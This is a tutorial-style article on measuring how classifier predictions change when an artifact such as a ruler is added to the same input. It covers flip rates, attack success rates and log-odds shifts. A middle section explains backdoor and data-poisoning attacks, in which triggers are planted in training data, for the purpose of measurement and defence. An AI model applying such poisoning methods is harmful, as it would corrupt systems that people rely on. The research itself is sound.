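# Measuring how much a classifier's predictions change when an artifact is added to or removed from the same input

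## The paired test and what it measures

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of moles into benign and malignant. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. The classifier can therefore learn to rely on anything that tends to accompany the right answer in those examples, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Suppose dermatologists laid a ruler beside most of the malignant moles they photographed but few of the benign ones. A ruler would then be good evidence of cancer in that collection, although it has no medical meaning.

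Such a feature is an artifact because it is irrelevant to the task but accompanied one class in the training data. That class, here the malignant one, is called the attacked class, and the artifact should push predictions towards it. The paired test directly measures shortcut reliance, which is the model's use of an artifact as evidence for a class. Researchers take two versions of an input that differ only in whether the artifact is present, run the classifier on both and compare the outputs. Over many inputs, they can count how many predictions flip, average the shift in the scores, or calculate the accuracy on a test set in which every input has the artifact.

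### From scores to a decision

For every input, the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. If every logit rises by 5, the probabilities do not change, because the factor $e^5$ cancels. So a rise in one logit does not by itself show that the class became more probable, since the other logits may have risen just as much.

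The log-odds of a class, $\log(p/(1-p))$, avoid this trouble. With two classes they are simply the difference between the two logits:

$$\ell = \log\frac{p_{\text{mal}}}{1-p_{\text{mal}}} = z_{\text{mal}} - z_{\text{ben}}$$

The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, converts log-odds $\ell$ to a probability $p$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 to about 0.88 and log-odds of −2 to about 0.12. These probabilities may not be calibrated, so an output of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten lesions with that output are malignant.

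Turning a classifier's score into a decision requires a threshold. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial skin-cancer classifier whose malignancy score runs from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as malignant. A screening clinic that worries about missing melanomas might set the threshold at 0.2, which is about −1.4 in log-odds, and this would change some decisions without any change to the model.

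### How an artifact becomes a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their smallest example, they trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape. It had learned to use the position of the objects rather than their shape. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, so those pictures could not have ruled out the position rule.

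In most practical cases, an artifact probably influences the classifier less than that, because it nearly always appears alongside genuine evidence for its class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) gives a milder example using logistic regression, which separates two classes of points with a straight line. On clean data, the line was at a right angle to the direction in which the classes really differed. Adding an artifact to some points of one class, as a larger value along the other axis, tilted the line. The classifier still got every point right, but it now used the artifact as well as the real signal.

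Not every model picks up every artifact, either. Anders and colleagues also trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits, each on data in which about a fifth of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. Accuracy on uncoloured digits was 98 to 99%, but when they gave that colour to every image in the validation set, five of the ten models dropped below 30%. The models with coloured 2s and coloured 4s had barely learned the colour, if at all. A model may therefore not learn a shortcut that is present in its training data, and one has to test the trained model to find out.

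### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the reliance

Developers normally measure accuracy on a random part of their data that they hold back from training. Because the split is random, an artifact appears in each class about as often in the test images as in the training images. In the extreme case where every malignant photograph contains a ruler and no benign one does, a model that detects rulers and a model that recognises melanoma give the same answer on every test image. Neither accuracy nor any other statistic computed from those answers can distinguish the two models.

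The test is, if anything, more misleading when the association is weaker. If rulers appear with 60% of the malignant lesions, they help the model classify some lesions that are hard to judge by eye, so relying on them raises the test score. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation data developers use to choose between models often have the same flaw. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore be chosen and then pass the final test.

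The error appears when the classifier is used somewhere else. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and based its predictions largely on the share of pneumonia patients at each hospital.

It is better to find a shortcut before it causes a failure of this kind. Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the decision, can help find one, but some may show the edges in a picture more than anything about the model. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on editing chest X-rays, cites studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Editing the suspected feature and running the model again avoids this problem because it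 measures the change in the model's own output.

### The pair and the paired gap

The two versions of an input are the artifact-absent copy, $x_0$, and the artifact-present copy, $x_1$. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, built such pairs from pictures of 130 skin lesions. They digitally added six scale bar designs from different manufacturers to each picture, giving one version without a bar and six with one. Without a bar, a commercial classifier recognised 87.9% of the benign lesions as benign. With four of the six designs, this fell to between 0% and 43.9%. Because the lesions were the same throughout, differences in how hard they were to diagnose cannot explain the fall.

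The paired gap is the change in one input's output from $x_0$ to $x_1$. In log-odds for the attacked class it is

$$\Delta = \ell(x_1) - \ell(x_0)$$

and a positive value means that the artifact moved the input towards the attacked class. The same subtraction works with probabilities. For decisions, one only records whether the predicted class changed.

The same change in log-odds can have quite different effects on the probability and the decision. Suppose a ruler adds 1.5 to the log-odds of malignancy. A photograph that starts at −1 ends at 0.5, so its probability of malignancy rises from 0.27 to 0.62, and at a threshold of 0.5 the decision switches to malignant. A photograph that starts at −4 ends at −2.5, so its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and the decision stays benign.

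Anders and colleagues define a closely related quantity for a whole set of inputs,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(h(x_i)) - f(x_i) \rVert$$

where $f$ is the model and $h$ is the operation that inserts the artifact. The bars take the size of each change and drop its sign. $S$ therefore registers that the model reacts to the artifact, but a push towards the attacked class and a push away from it count alike. The paired gap keeps the sign, which matters for shortcut reliance because the artifact ought to push in a known direction.

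### What pairing removes

Good pairs take work to make. It is easier to compare real inputs that happen to have the artifact with real inputs that do not. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses this comparison as a first screen. It collects texts that contain a suspect cue but whose correct label differs from the one usually associated with that cue, and records how often the classifier predicts the cue's usual label anyway. A statistical test then checks whether this rate is higher than in texts without the cue. Only cues that pass the test go on to the more demanding stage, which uses edited texts.

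As a screen this is sensible. As a measurement it mixes two things. Let $A$ be a group of images with the artifact, $B$ a group without it, and let a bar stand for the average over a group. Then

$$\overline{\ell(x_1)}_A - \overline{\ell(x_0)}_B = \overline{\left[\ell(x_1)-\ell(x_0)\right]}_A + \left[\overline{\ell(x_0)}_A - \overline{\ell(x_0)}_B\right]$$

The left side is the group comparison. The right side is the average paired gap plus the difference in how the two groups would have scored with no artifact in either. That difference can be large even for a classifier that ignores rulers. Dermatologists are more likely to measure lesions that look worrying, so even among benign lesions the ones with rulers probably look worse, and a model that judged only the lesion would score them higher. In a paired test, $A$ and $B$ are the same images, so this difference is zero.

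Random assignment of the artifact to images would also make the extra term zero on average, but in any one experiment the term would still add noise. Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3 across images, both with and without the artifact, and the log-odds of an image's two copies correlate at 0.95. For $n$ images per group, the variance of the group comparison is $(9+9)/n = 18/n$. For $n$ pairs, it is $(9+9-2\times0.95\times9)/n = 0.9/n$. For the same precision, the group comparison would need twenty times as many images per group as the paired test has pairs. Anders and colleagues object to comparing group averages because of small samples and because the comparison allows no analysis of single inputs.

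A classifier differs from a patient on that second objection. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. Researchers can estimate the average effect by randomising, but they generally cannot tell whether everyone improved a little or a few people improved a lot. Some trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but by the second treatment time has passed and the first may still be having an effect.

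A trained classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. If it has a random step at prediction time, one has to fix the randomness or average over repeated runs. Running the classifier on $x_0$ does not affect its output on $x_1$, so both outcomes can be observed for every input. Each gap is therefore measured directly instead of estimated, and any inputs with very large gaps can be identified. The remaining uncertainty is how well the gaps in the test images represent the gaps in untested images.

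### Two assumptions

The measures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the edit changes only the artifact, so nothing else in the input can account for the gap between the two predictions. The second is that the edit leaves the true label unchanged, as when a benign lesion is still benign with a ruler beside it.

The paired test assumes that the edit changes only the artifact, which is hard to achieve. Julia Winkler of the University of Heidelberg and her colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), photographed 130 lesions with and without surgical marker ink on the skin. The classifier recognised 84.1% of the benign lesions without ink and 45.8% with it. They also removed the ink by cropping the images to the lesion. If cropping had removed only the ink, the figure should have returned to about 84%, but it rose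 to 97.2%. The crop almost certainly changed something else that the classifier responds to, perhaps the amount of surrounding skin or the size of the lesion in the frame.

An edit can also hide genuine evidence. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of synthetic speech, which can exploit the silences around the words because real and fake recordings in the usual datasets differ there. They regard added silence as a clean edit because it doesn't alter the traces of speech synthesis. Cutting out a band of frequencies is ambiguous, because the traces may lie in that band. However, their detectors work on clips of about 4 seconds and the added silence lasted 4 seconds, so if they trimmed the clips after adding silence at the start, hardly any speech would have remained.

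Adding or removing a ruler clearly leaves the true label unchanged, but other edits may not. The word "brilliant" in a film review is part of the review's content, not an artifact, so inserting it changes the review itself. Generated images may also differ in more than the intended edit. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used separate classifiers to check whether their edits preserved the other attributes. When they changed the direction from which an X-ray appears to be taken, the classifier's finding on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) matched the original in 71% to 76% of the images, depending on the editing method. Some mismatches may be the classifier's own errors, but a pair whose diagnosis might have changed is weak evidence about a shortcut.

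### An example with 1,000 images

The numbers below are invented. We run a skin-lesion classifier on 800 benign and 200 malignant images, each with and without the artifact, and both assumptions hold. The artifact appeared with malignant images in training, so malignant is the attacked class.

| True class | Prediction on $x_0$ | Images | Change on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign (correct) | 720 | 120 turn malignant |
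| Benign | Malignant (wrong) | 80 | 4 turn benign |
| Malignant | Malignant (correct) | 150 | 2 turn benign |
| Malignant | Benign (wrong) | 50 | 30 turn malignant |

Most of the changes run towards the attacked class, but a few images in each true class move the other way.

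## Flip rates

The simplest measure is the flip rate. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, defines it as the fraction of examples whose predicted label changes when the researchers remove or perturb a shortcut feature. This gross flip rate counts changes in any direction. Shortcut reliance should mostly produce changes towards the attacked class, so it also helps to compute a directed flip rate and a net change.

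### Gross, directed and net

Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for an input $x$, $a$ for the attacked class and $n$ for the number of pairs. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gross flip rate is the share of all pairs whose prediction changes:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_1^{(i)}) \neq \hat y(x_0^{(i)})\right]$$

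The directed flip rate looks only at inputs that the model does not already assign to the attacked class, and gives the share of them that the artifact moves there:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_0^{(i)}) \neq a \text{ and } \hat y(x_1^{(i)}) = a\right]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_0^{(i)}) \neq a\right]}$$

The net change is the difference in how often the model predicts the attacked class with and without the artifact:

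$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_1^{(i)}) = a\right] - \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_0^{(i)}) = a\right]\right)$$

In the example with 1,000 skin images, adding the artifact changes 156 predictions, so the gross flip rate is 15.6%. The classifier calls 770 images benign without the artifact and calls 150 of those malignant with it, so the directed flip rate is 19.5%. In total, it calls 230 images malignant without the artifact and 374 with it, a net change of 144 images, or 14.4 percentage points.

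The gross rate measures how often adding a ruler changes the classifier's prediction in either direction. The directed rate is the probability that adding a ruler to an image the classifier calls benign changes the prediction to malignant. The net change is the number of extra malignant findings a clinic would see if someone laid a ruler beside every lesion.

The net change can be zero while the artifact changes many decisions. If the ruler turned 75 benign predictions malignant and 75 malignant predictions benign, the gross rate would be 15% and the net change nothing. That pattern would suggest a classifier that the edit disturbs, but not one that treats rulers as evidence of cancer. In the example the counts are 150 and 6, which is what reliance should look like. (McNemar's test compares these two counts, and the section on statistical tests covers it.)

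With more than two classes, a prediction can also move between two classes unrelated to the artifact. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, studied a classifier of 26 ship types. They pasted the hull of one type onto a ship of another type and left the superstructure, the part above the deck, unchanged. In 476 such composites, the classifier predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the pasted hull's type only 4.8% of the time, and some third type in the remaining 22% or so. If it had recognised all these ships before the swap, the gross flip rate would be about 27% and the rate directed towards the hull's type about 5%. Most of the flips would then reflect confusion rather than reliance on the hull, so the gross rate alone could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that hulls decide the class.

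### The denominator

Mohammad and Younis's main measure of reliance counts flips only among images that the classifier got right before the edit. In the skin example, 122 of those 870 images flip, or 14.0%. This makes sense if the concern is damage to correct decisions, but it excludes the 30 melanomas that the classifier missed without the ruler and caught with it. Those predictions became correct because of the ruler, so they are as much evidence of reliance as the 120 benign lesions whose predictions changed to malignant.

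The denominator also sets the highest value a rate can reach. If the ruler turned every prediction malignant, the directed rate would be 100% but the gross rate would be 77%, because the classifier already predicted malignant for the other 23% of the images. If a classifier already predicted the attacked class for half of a test set, and every flip was towards that class, a gross rate of 45% would be close to the maximum of 50%. Readers therefore need the denominator and the starting predictions to tell a moderate effect from a nearly total one.

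### The attack success rate

Security researchers developed a similar measure for backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. When the trigger is present, the model outputs a label that the attacker chose. The trigger is a deliberately planted artifact, and the target label is the attacked class.

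*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reported the error on triggered images measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error meant a successful attack. It did not yet use a named success rate. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, this error was at most 0.09% for attacks that mapped one digit to another. In a second study, which added stickers to pictures of stop signs, the model classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of them as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker.

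Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) named the attack success rate and defined it as the percentage of backdoor instances that the model classifies as the target label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wrote it as a conditional probability:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

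Here $f$ is the trained model, $T$ inserts the trigger and $y$ is the true label. The condition leaves out inputs that belong to the target class, because a correct model would give them that label anyway. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the same calculation as taking test inputs from every class except the target, inserting the trigger, relabeling them all as the target class and computing the accuracy.

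The attack success rate conditions on the true label, whereas the directed flip rate conditions on the model's own prediction for the artifact-absent copy. In the skin example, 800 images are truly benign. The classifier labels 196 of them malignant when the ruler is present, which gives an attack success rate of 24.5%. It also labels 80 of them malignant without the ruler, so it would score 10% even if it ignored rulers. Such errors had little effect on the attack success rate for the digits, where the ordinary model misclassified only 0.5% of clean images, but they matter much more in medicine, where classifiers make many more mistakes.

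The same 1,000 pairs therefore give five different figures:

| Measure | Count | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross flip rate | 156 changes | 1,000 pairs | 15.6% |
| Directed flip rate | 150 turn malignant | 770 first predicted benign | 19.5% |
| Net change | 150 − 6 | 1,000 pairs | 14.4 points |
| Flips among correct predictions | 122 changes | 870 first predicted correctly | 14.0% |
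| Attack success rate | 196 predicted malignant | 800 truly benign | 24.5% |

Backdoor results are also a poor guide to how large a flip rate to expect from a natural artifact. In the standard attack, the poisoned images carry wrong labels, so only the trigger can explain the label. Turner and colleagues tried the attack using only correctly labelled images of the target class, which is much closer to the case of rulers that happen to accompany melanomas. The attack mostly failed, and even with 25% poisoning, only one class had an attack success rate above 50%. They argue that the model can classify such images by their ordinary features, so it has little need to learn the trigger. They got the attack to work by first making the poisoned images harder to classify. A directed flip rate of 20% for a ruler would be a serious finding in a classifier that nobody attacked, even though it is far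 below the 90% for stop signs.

Backdoor research also has a control that carries over well to flip rates. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* reports the success rate for a "wrong key", a trigger other than the one planted, for which the expected rate is 0%. For skin images, one could insert an object that accompanied neither class in training, such as a coin. If the coin flips as many predictions as a ruler does, the classifier is probably reacting to any foreign object rather than to something it learned about rulers.

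### Flip probability in ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used flips to measure general stability. Their benchmark ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ very slightly, for example because the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

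$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$$

which compares each frame with the one before. If a prediction changes once in 31 frames and stays changed, the sequence contributes only 1/30. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare every noisy frame with the clean first one. That version is a gross flip rate in the sense used here, with the clean image as $x_0$. There is no attacked class in either version, since nobody expects a one-pixel slide to favour a particular answer.

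In ImageNet-P, the "flip rate" is a model's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. A flip rate of 60% means the model flips 60% as often as AlexNet, not that 60% of its predictions changed.

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to use the predicted probabilities directly because networks differ in calibration. Counting flips has an advantage here. Doubling every log-odds value that a classifier outputs would make it look far more confident and double every log-odds gap, but it would not change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, so every flip rate would stay the same.

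A flip occurs only when the top class changes. With 1,000 classes, an artifact could move the attacked class from 40th place to second without causing a flip. ImageNet-P has a separate measure for reshuffling among the five most likely classes, which would detect some of these changes.

### Dependence on the threshold

The main weakness of every flip rate is that it mixes the size of the shift with the position from which the input started. Suppose a two-class model calls a lesion malignant if its log-odds exceed a threshold $\tau$, and the artifact adds $\Delta > 0$. The prediction turns malignant exactly when

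$$\tau - \Delta < \ell(x_0) \leq \tau$$

So the flip rate is the share of inputs that lie in a band of width $\Delta$ just below the threshold. A gain of 0.1 that starts from −0.05 counts as a flip, but a gain of 5.5 that starts from −6 does not.

Take two invented models and five benign images. In both models the ruler adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of every image.

| Image | Model A, $x_0$ | Model A, $x_1$ | Model B, $x_0$ | Model B, $x_1$ |
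|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

At a probability threshold of 0.5, which is 0 in log-odds, model A flips on none of the images and model B flips on four of five. Both models respond to the ruler identically, but model B was less sure without it that the lesions were benign. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 0.2, or about −1.4 in log-odds, model A flips on images 4 and 5, for a gross rate of 40%. Model B flips only on image 1, because it already calls the other four malignant without the ruler. Its gross rate is 20%, so model A now has the higher rate. Model B's directed rate is now 100%, but it is based on a single image.

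The flip rate correctly shows that rulers cause more false alarms with model B at the 0.5 threshold, but it is wrong as a measure of how much the model relies on the ruler, since the reliance is the same. People are most likely to confuse false alarms with reliance when they compare a model before and after an attempted repair. If the repair, or just longer training, makes the model more confident, predictions move away from the threshold and the flip rate falls even if the ruler adds as much as before.

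A flip rate of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. On one of the datasets in *Belief-Sim*, the language model Qwen had a flip rate of 0.11 after the researchers retrained all its weights and 0 after they retrained only its head, the last part of the network. Zero flips could mean that the head-only version did not use the shortcut or that its probabilities changed without crossing the threshold. *Belief-Sim* also reports the average change in probability, which helps distinguish the two cases.

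Thresholds also differ between studies. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* deals with security systems such as face recognition, so it counts a prediction only if its probability exceeds 0.85 and treats anything lower as "not sure". A trigger that raised the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.80 would not count as a success, though it would at a threshold of 0.5. The paper drops the 0.85 requirement for the wrong-key control, which makes the control harder to pass.

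Xing and colleagues gave six public classifiers the chest X-rays described earlier, which were edited to add or remove pleural effusion. Each classifier used the threshold that maximized the sum of its sensitivity and specificity, and these thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. The share of images whose effusion finding flipped ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. These flips do not measure shortcut reliance, because the edits were supposed to change the diagnosis. They do show how much flip rates can vary on identical images, partly because some of the classifiers are better than others. All six classifiers ranked the seven editing methods in nearly the same order, which suggests that comparisons between flip rates are more trustworthy than their absolute levels.

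### Flip rates where the reliance is known

Researchers can test whether a flip rate detects a shortcut by planting one in the training data. Mohammad and Younis tinted the hulls of ships red or blue so that the colour agreed with the label in 90% of the training images. They trained classifiers in five ways, including ordinary training and methods designed to remove the shortcut, and then recoloured the hulls in test images. The flip rate was 0.39 after ordinary training and 0.12 after the best removal method. They repeated the experiment with a tinted background and with a watermark too small for the model to learn. For the watermark, the corresponding rates were 0.08 and 0.02.

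Colour shortcuts of three strengths, planted in pictures of cars, produced flip rates of 0.82, 0.30 and 0.05. Across the three shortcuts, the flip rate correlated at −0.97 with worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on images where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. This is good evidence that flip rates rank models correctly, at least when the models do the same task and differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut.

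Some flips have nothing to do with reliance, as shown by the rate of 0.08 for a watermark that the model had not learned. In their main experiments, Mohammad and Younis swap parts between ships of different types, then repeat each swap with a part from another ship of the same type. The same-type swap leaves the same seams but should not change the answer. Swapping in one part from a different type changed whether the classifier recognised the ship 18% of the time on average, but only 6 percentage points remained after subtracting the rate for same-type swaps. About two-thirds of the flips therefore came from the editing itself and from ordinary variation between ships of one type. The subtraction assumes that both kinds of swap leave equally disruptive traces, which is plausible but hard to prove. For a ruler, an equivalent control would be to paste in a patch of ordinary skin of the same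 size.

### An audit of chest X-ray classifiers

Xing and colleagues controlled the training bias of classifiers that detect pleural effusion, then audited them with a gross flip rate, which they call the change rate. The artifact was the X-ray view. The X-rays enter from the back in the PA view, usually with the patient standing, and from the front in the AP view, often with the patient lying down.

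The researchers sampled images from NIH-14, a public collection of chest X-rays, at ten levels of bias. The level, which ran from 0.50 to 0.95, is the probability that they assigned an X-ray with effusion to the PA view. At the top level, 81.0% of the PA images in the training data showed effusion, against 0.6% of the AP images. At each level they trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, with five-fold cross-validation. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four, so no one's X-rays appeared in both training and testing. They then generated a copy of every test image with the other view and checked whether the effusion prediction changed.

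The change rate rose from 11% at the lowest bias to 47% at the highest, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and change rate, where 1 would mean an unbroken rise. The control used random edits that leave the view alone, such as mirroring the image, shifting it slightly or altering its brightness and contrast. The change rate for these edits stayed flat across the ten bias levels, so the biased classifiers had not merely become more sensitive to any alteration.

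Over the same ten levels, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, but fell towards chance on the generated images with the view changed as the bias grew. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with effusion a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it needs no threshold. An AUC of 0.75 on real images would, by itself, give little reason to suspect that one of these models relied on the view.

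However, the AUC on real images did decline, which is a little odd. At the highest level of bias, a classifier that used only the view would reach an AUC of about 0.96 on images with the same bias as the training data. Xing and colleagues describe their test sets as biased too, but an AUC near 0.7 suggests that the association between view and label was much weaker in the test images. If the test set had been as biased as the training data, AUC would probably have risen and hidden the shortcut even better.

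The 11% change rate at the lowest bias level is also hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues call this level unbiased, but 17.9% of its PA images show effusion, compared with 9.9% of its AP images, so the view still carries some information about effusion. Some flips may also come from edits that accidentally changed the signs of effusion, a concern from their own checks on the generated images. Random mirroring and shifting cannot rule this out because they do not use the generator. The rise in the change rate with bias is therefore much stronger evidence of reliance on the view than the rate at any one level. The change rate also counts flips in both directions, so it does not show how many were AP images that turned positive when the generator made them look like PA images, which is what reliance on this shortcut predicts.

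### A separate experiment on removing the shortcut

Xing and colleagues then tested whether generated images could reduce the reliance as well as reveal it. This experiment used three bias levels and its own untreated classifiers. One treatment duplicated images of the rarer combinations of view and diagnosis. Another used ordinary random augmentation, such as cropping and rotating. The third, counterfactual augmentation, added copies of the training images with the view changed. All three training sets were twice the size of the original. The change rates below use a decision threshold of 0.5 and are averages over five folds.

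| Training data | Bias 0.50 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| Duplicated rare combinations | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
| Random augmentation | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

At the strongest bias, counterfactual augmentation cut the change rate from 0.593 to 0.115. The right baseline for 0.115 is 0.593, not the 47% from the audit, although the audit also measured untreated classifiers at this bias level. The untreated rate had a standard deviation of 0.197 across folds, so a gap of that size between the two experiments is not surprising.

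Counterfactual augmentation did not lower the AUC on real images at this level, which was 0.712 compared with 0.703 for the untreated classifiers. On images with the view changed, the AUC was 0.683 with augmentation and 0.531 without it.

A classifier trained on generated images might adapt to the generator's edits rather than learn to ignore the view. To guard against this, Xing and colleagues produced the training copies with one version of their generator and the test copies with another. The versions differ in which parts the researchers adapted to NIH-14, but they share a basic design, so a quirk common to both could still make the improvement look somewhat larger than it is.

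## Mean shifts in logits and probabilities

The mean shift is the difference between a classifier's outputs with and without the artifact, averaged over inputs. It measures how far predictions move and needs no decision threshold, whereas a flip rate only counts predictions that cross one. Researchers can compute the shift in the attacked class's logit, probability or log-odds, and this choice can decide which of two models appears to rely more on an artifact.

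### Three averages

Write $z_a$, $p_a$ and $\ell_a$ for the logit, probability and log-odds of the attacked class $a$. Over $n$ pairs, the mean shifts are

$$\overline{\Delta z} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[z_a(x_1^{(i)}) - z_a(x_0^{(i)})\right]$$

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_a(x_1^{(i)}) - p_a(x_0^{(i)})\right]$$

$$\overline{\Delta \ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_a(x_1^{(i)}) - \ell_a(x_0^{(i)})\right]$$

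A positive value means that the artifact moved the inputs towards the attacked class on average.

Models A and B are the two invented classifiers in which adding a ruler raised the log-odds of every image by exactly 1. Their flip rates at a threshold of 0.5 were 0% and 80%, but both have a mean shift in log-odds of 1, which correctly reflects their identical response to the ruler. Their mean shifts in probability are 0.11 and 0.22. Model B's is larger because its images start closer to a probability of 0.5, where the same change in log-odds changes the probability more.

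### Why a single logit misleads

Adding a constant to every logit changes no probability, so an edit that raises all the logits equally, perhaps by sharpening the picture's contrast, would wrongly register as a shift towards the attacked class. The measured shift can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a classifier distinguishes melanoma from two harmless growths, moles and keratoses, and adding a ruler to one image changes the classifier's output as follows.

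| Output | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma logit | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Mole logit | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Keratosis logit | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Probability of melanoma | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Log-odds of melanoma | −1.13 | −2.05 | −0.92 |
| Melanoma logit minus mole logit | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Melanoma logit minus keratosis logit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The melanoma logit rose, but the probability of melanoma fell by more than half, because the mole logit rose further.

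The log-odds avoid this error because they compare the class with all its rivals together:

$$\ell_a = \log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = z_a - \log\sum_{j\neq a} e^{z_j}$$

A constant added to every logit cancels on the right-hand side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives the log-odds from the softmax formula in this way. It warns that statisticians call the log-odds the "logit", while machine-learning researchers use that word for the raw scores.

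The difference between two logits also removes the constant, but it depends on which rival class is chosen. In the table, the ruler lowers the melanoma logit relative to the mole logit but leaves it unchanged relative to the keratosis logit. The difference from the mole logit is the right measure if the concern is that rulers make the classifier mistake moles for melanomas, but the log-odds are better if any false alarm counts. Neither measure requires the raw scores, since $z_a - z_b = \log p_a - \log p_b$. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses the same kind of identity to express a distance between models in log-probabilities.

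Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a language model into another and measure the change in output. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but note that it can rise either because the model got better at one answer or because it got worse at the other. An edit that only damages the model's processing pushes its output towards uniform, which can look like a push towards whichever answer had the lower logit.

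A large sticker that makes a benign lesion harder to see may raise the classifier's log-odds of malignancy from −4 to −2, even if the classifier doesn't treat stickers as evidence of cancer. Adding stickers to images of malignant lesions helps separate the two explanations. If the sticker only hides the lesion, the log-odds should fall towards 0, but if the classifier associates stickers with malignancy, they should rise.

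When a model answers in text, the measured shift can depend on the prompt. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and text and reply in text. They scored malignancy as the log-probability of the answer "malignant", averaged over the word's tokens. They then added blue and purple dots, resembling dermatologists' ink marks, to generated images of skin. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy on both light and dark skin. With example cases added to the prompt, the effect persisted only on dark skin.

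A mean shift for such a model is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the set of images. The log-probability of "malignant" can also rise because the model has become more likely to give any verdict at all, rather than other text. Subtracting the log-probability of "benign" removes that part of the change.

### Saturation

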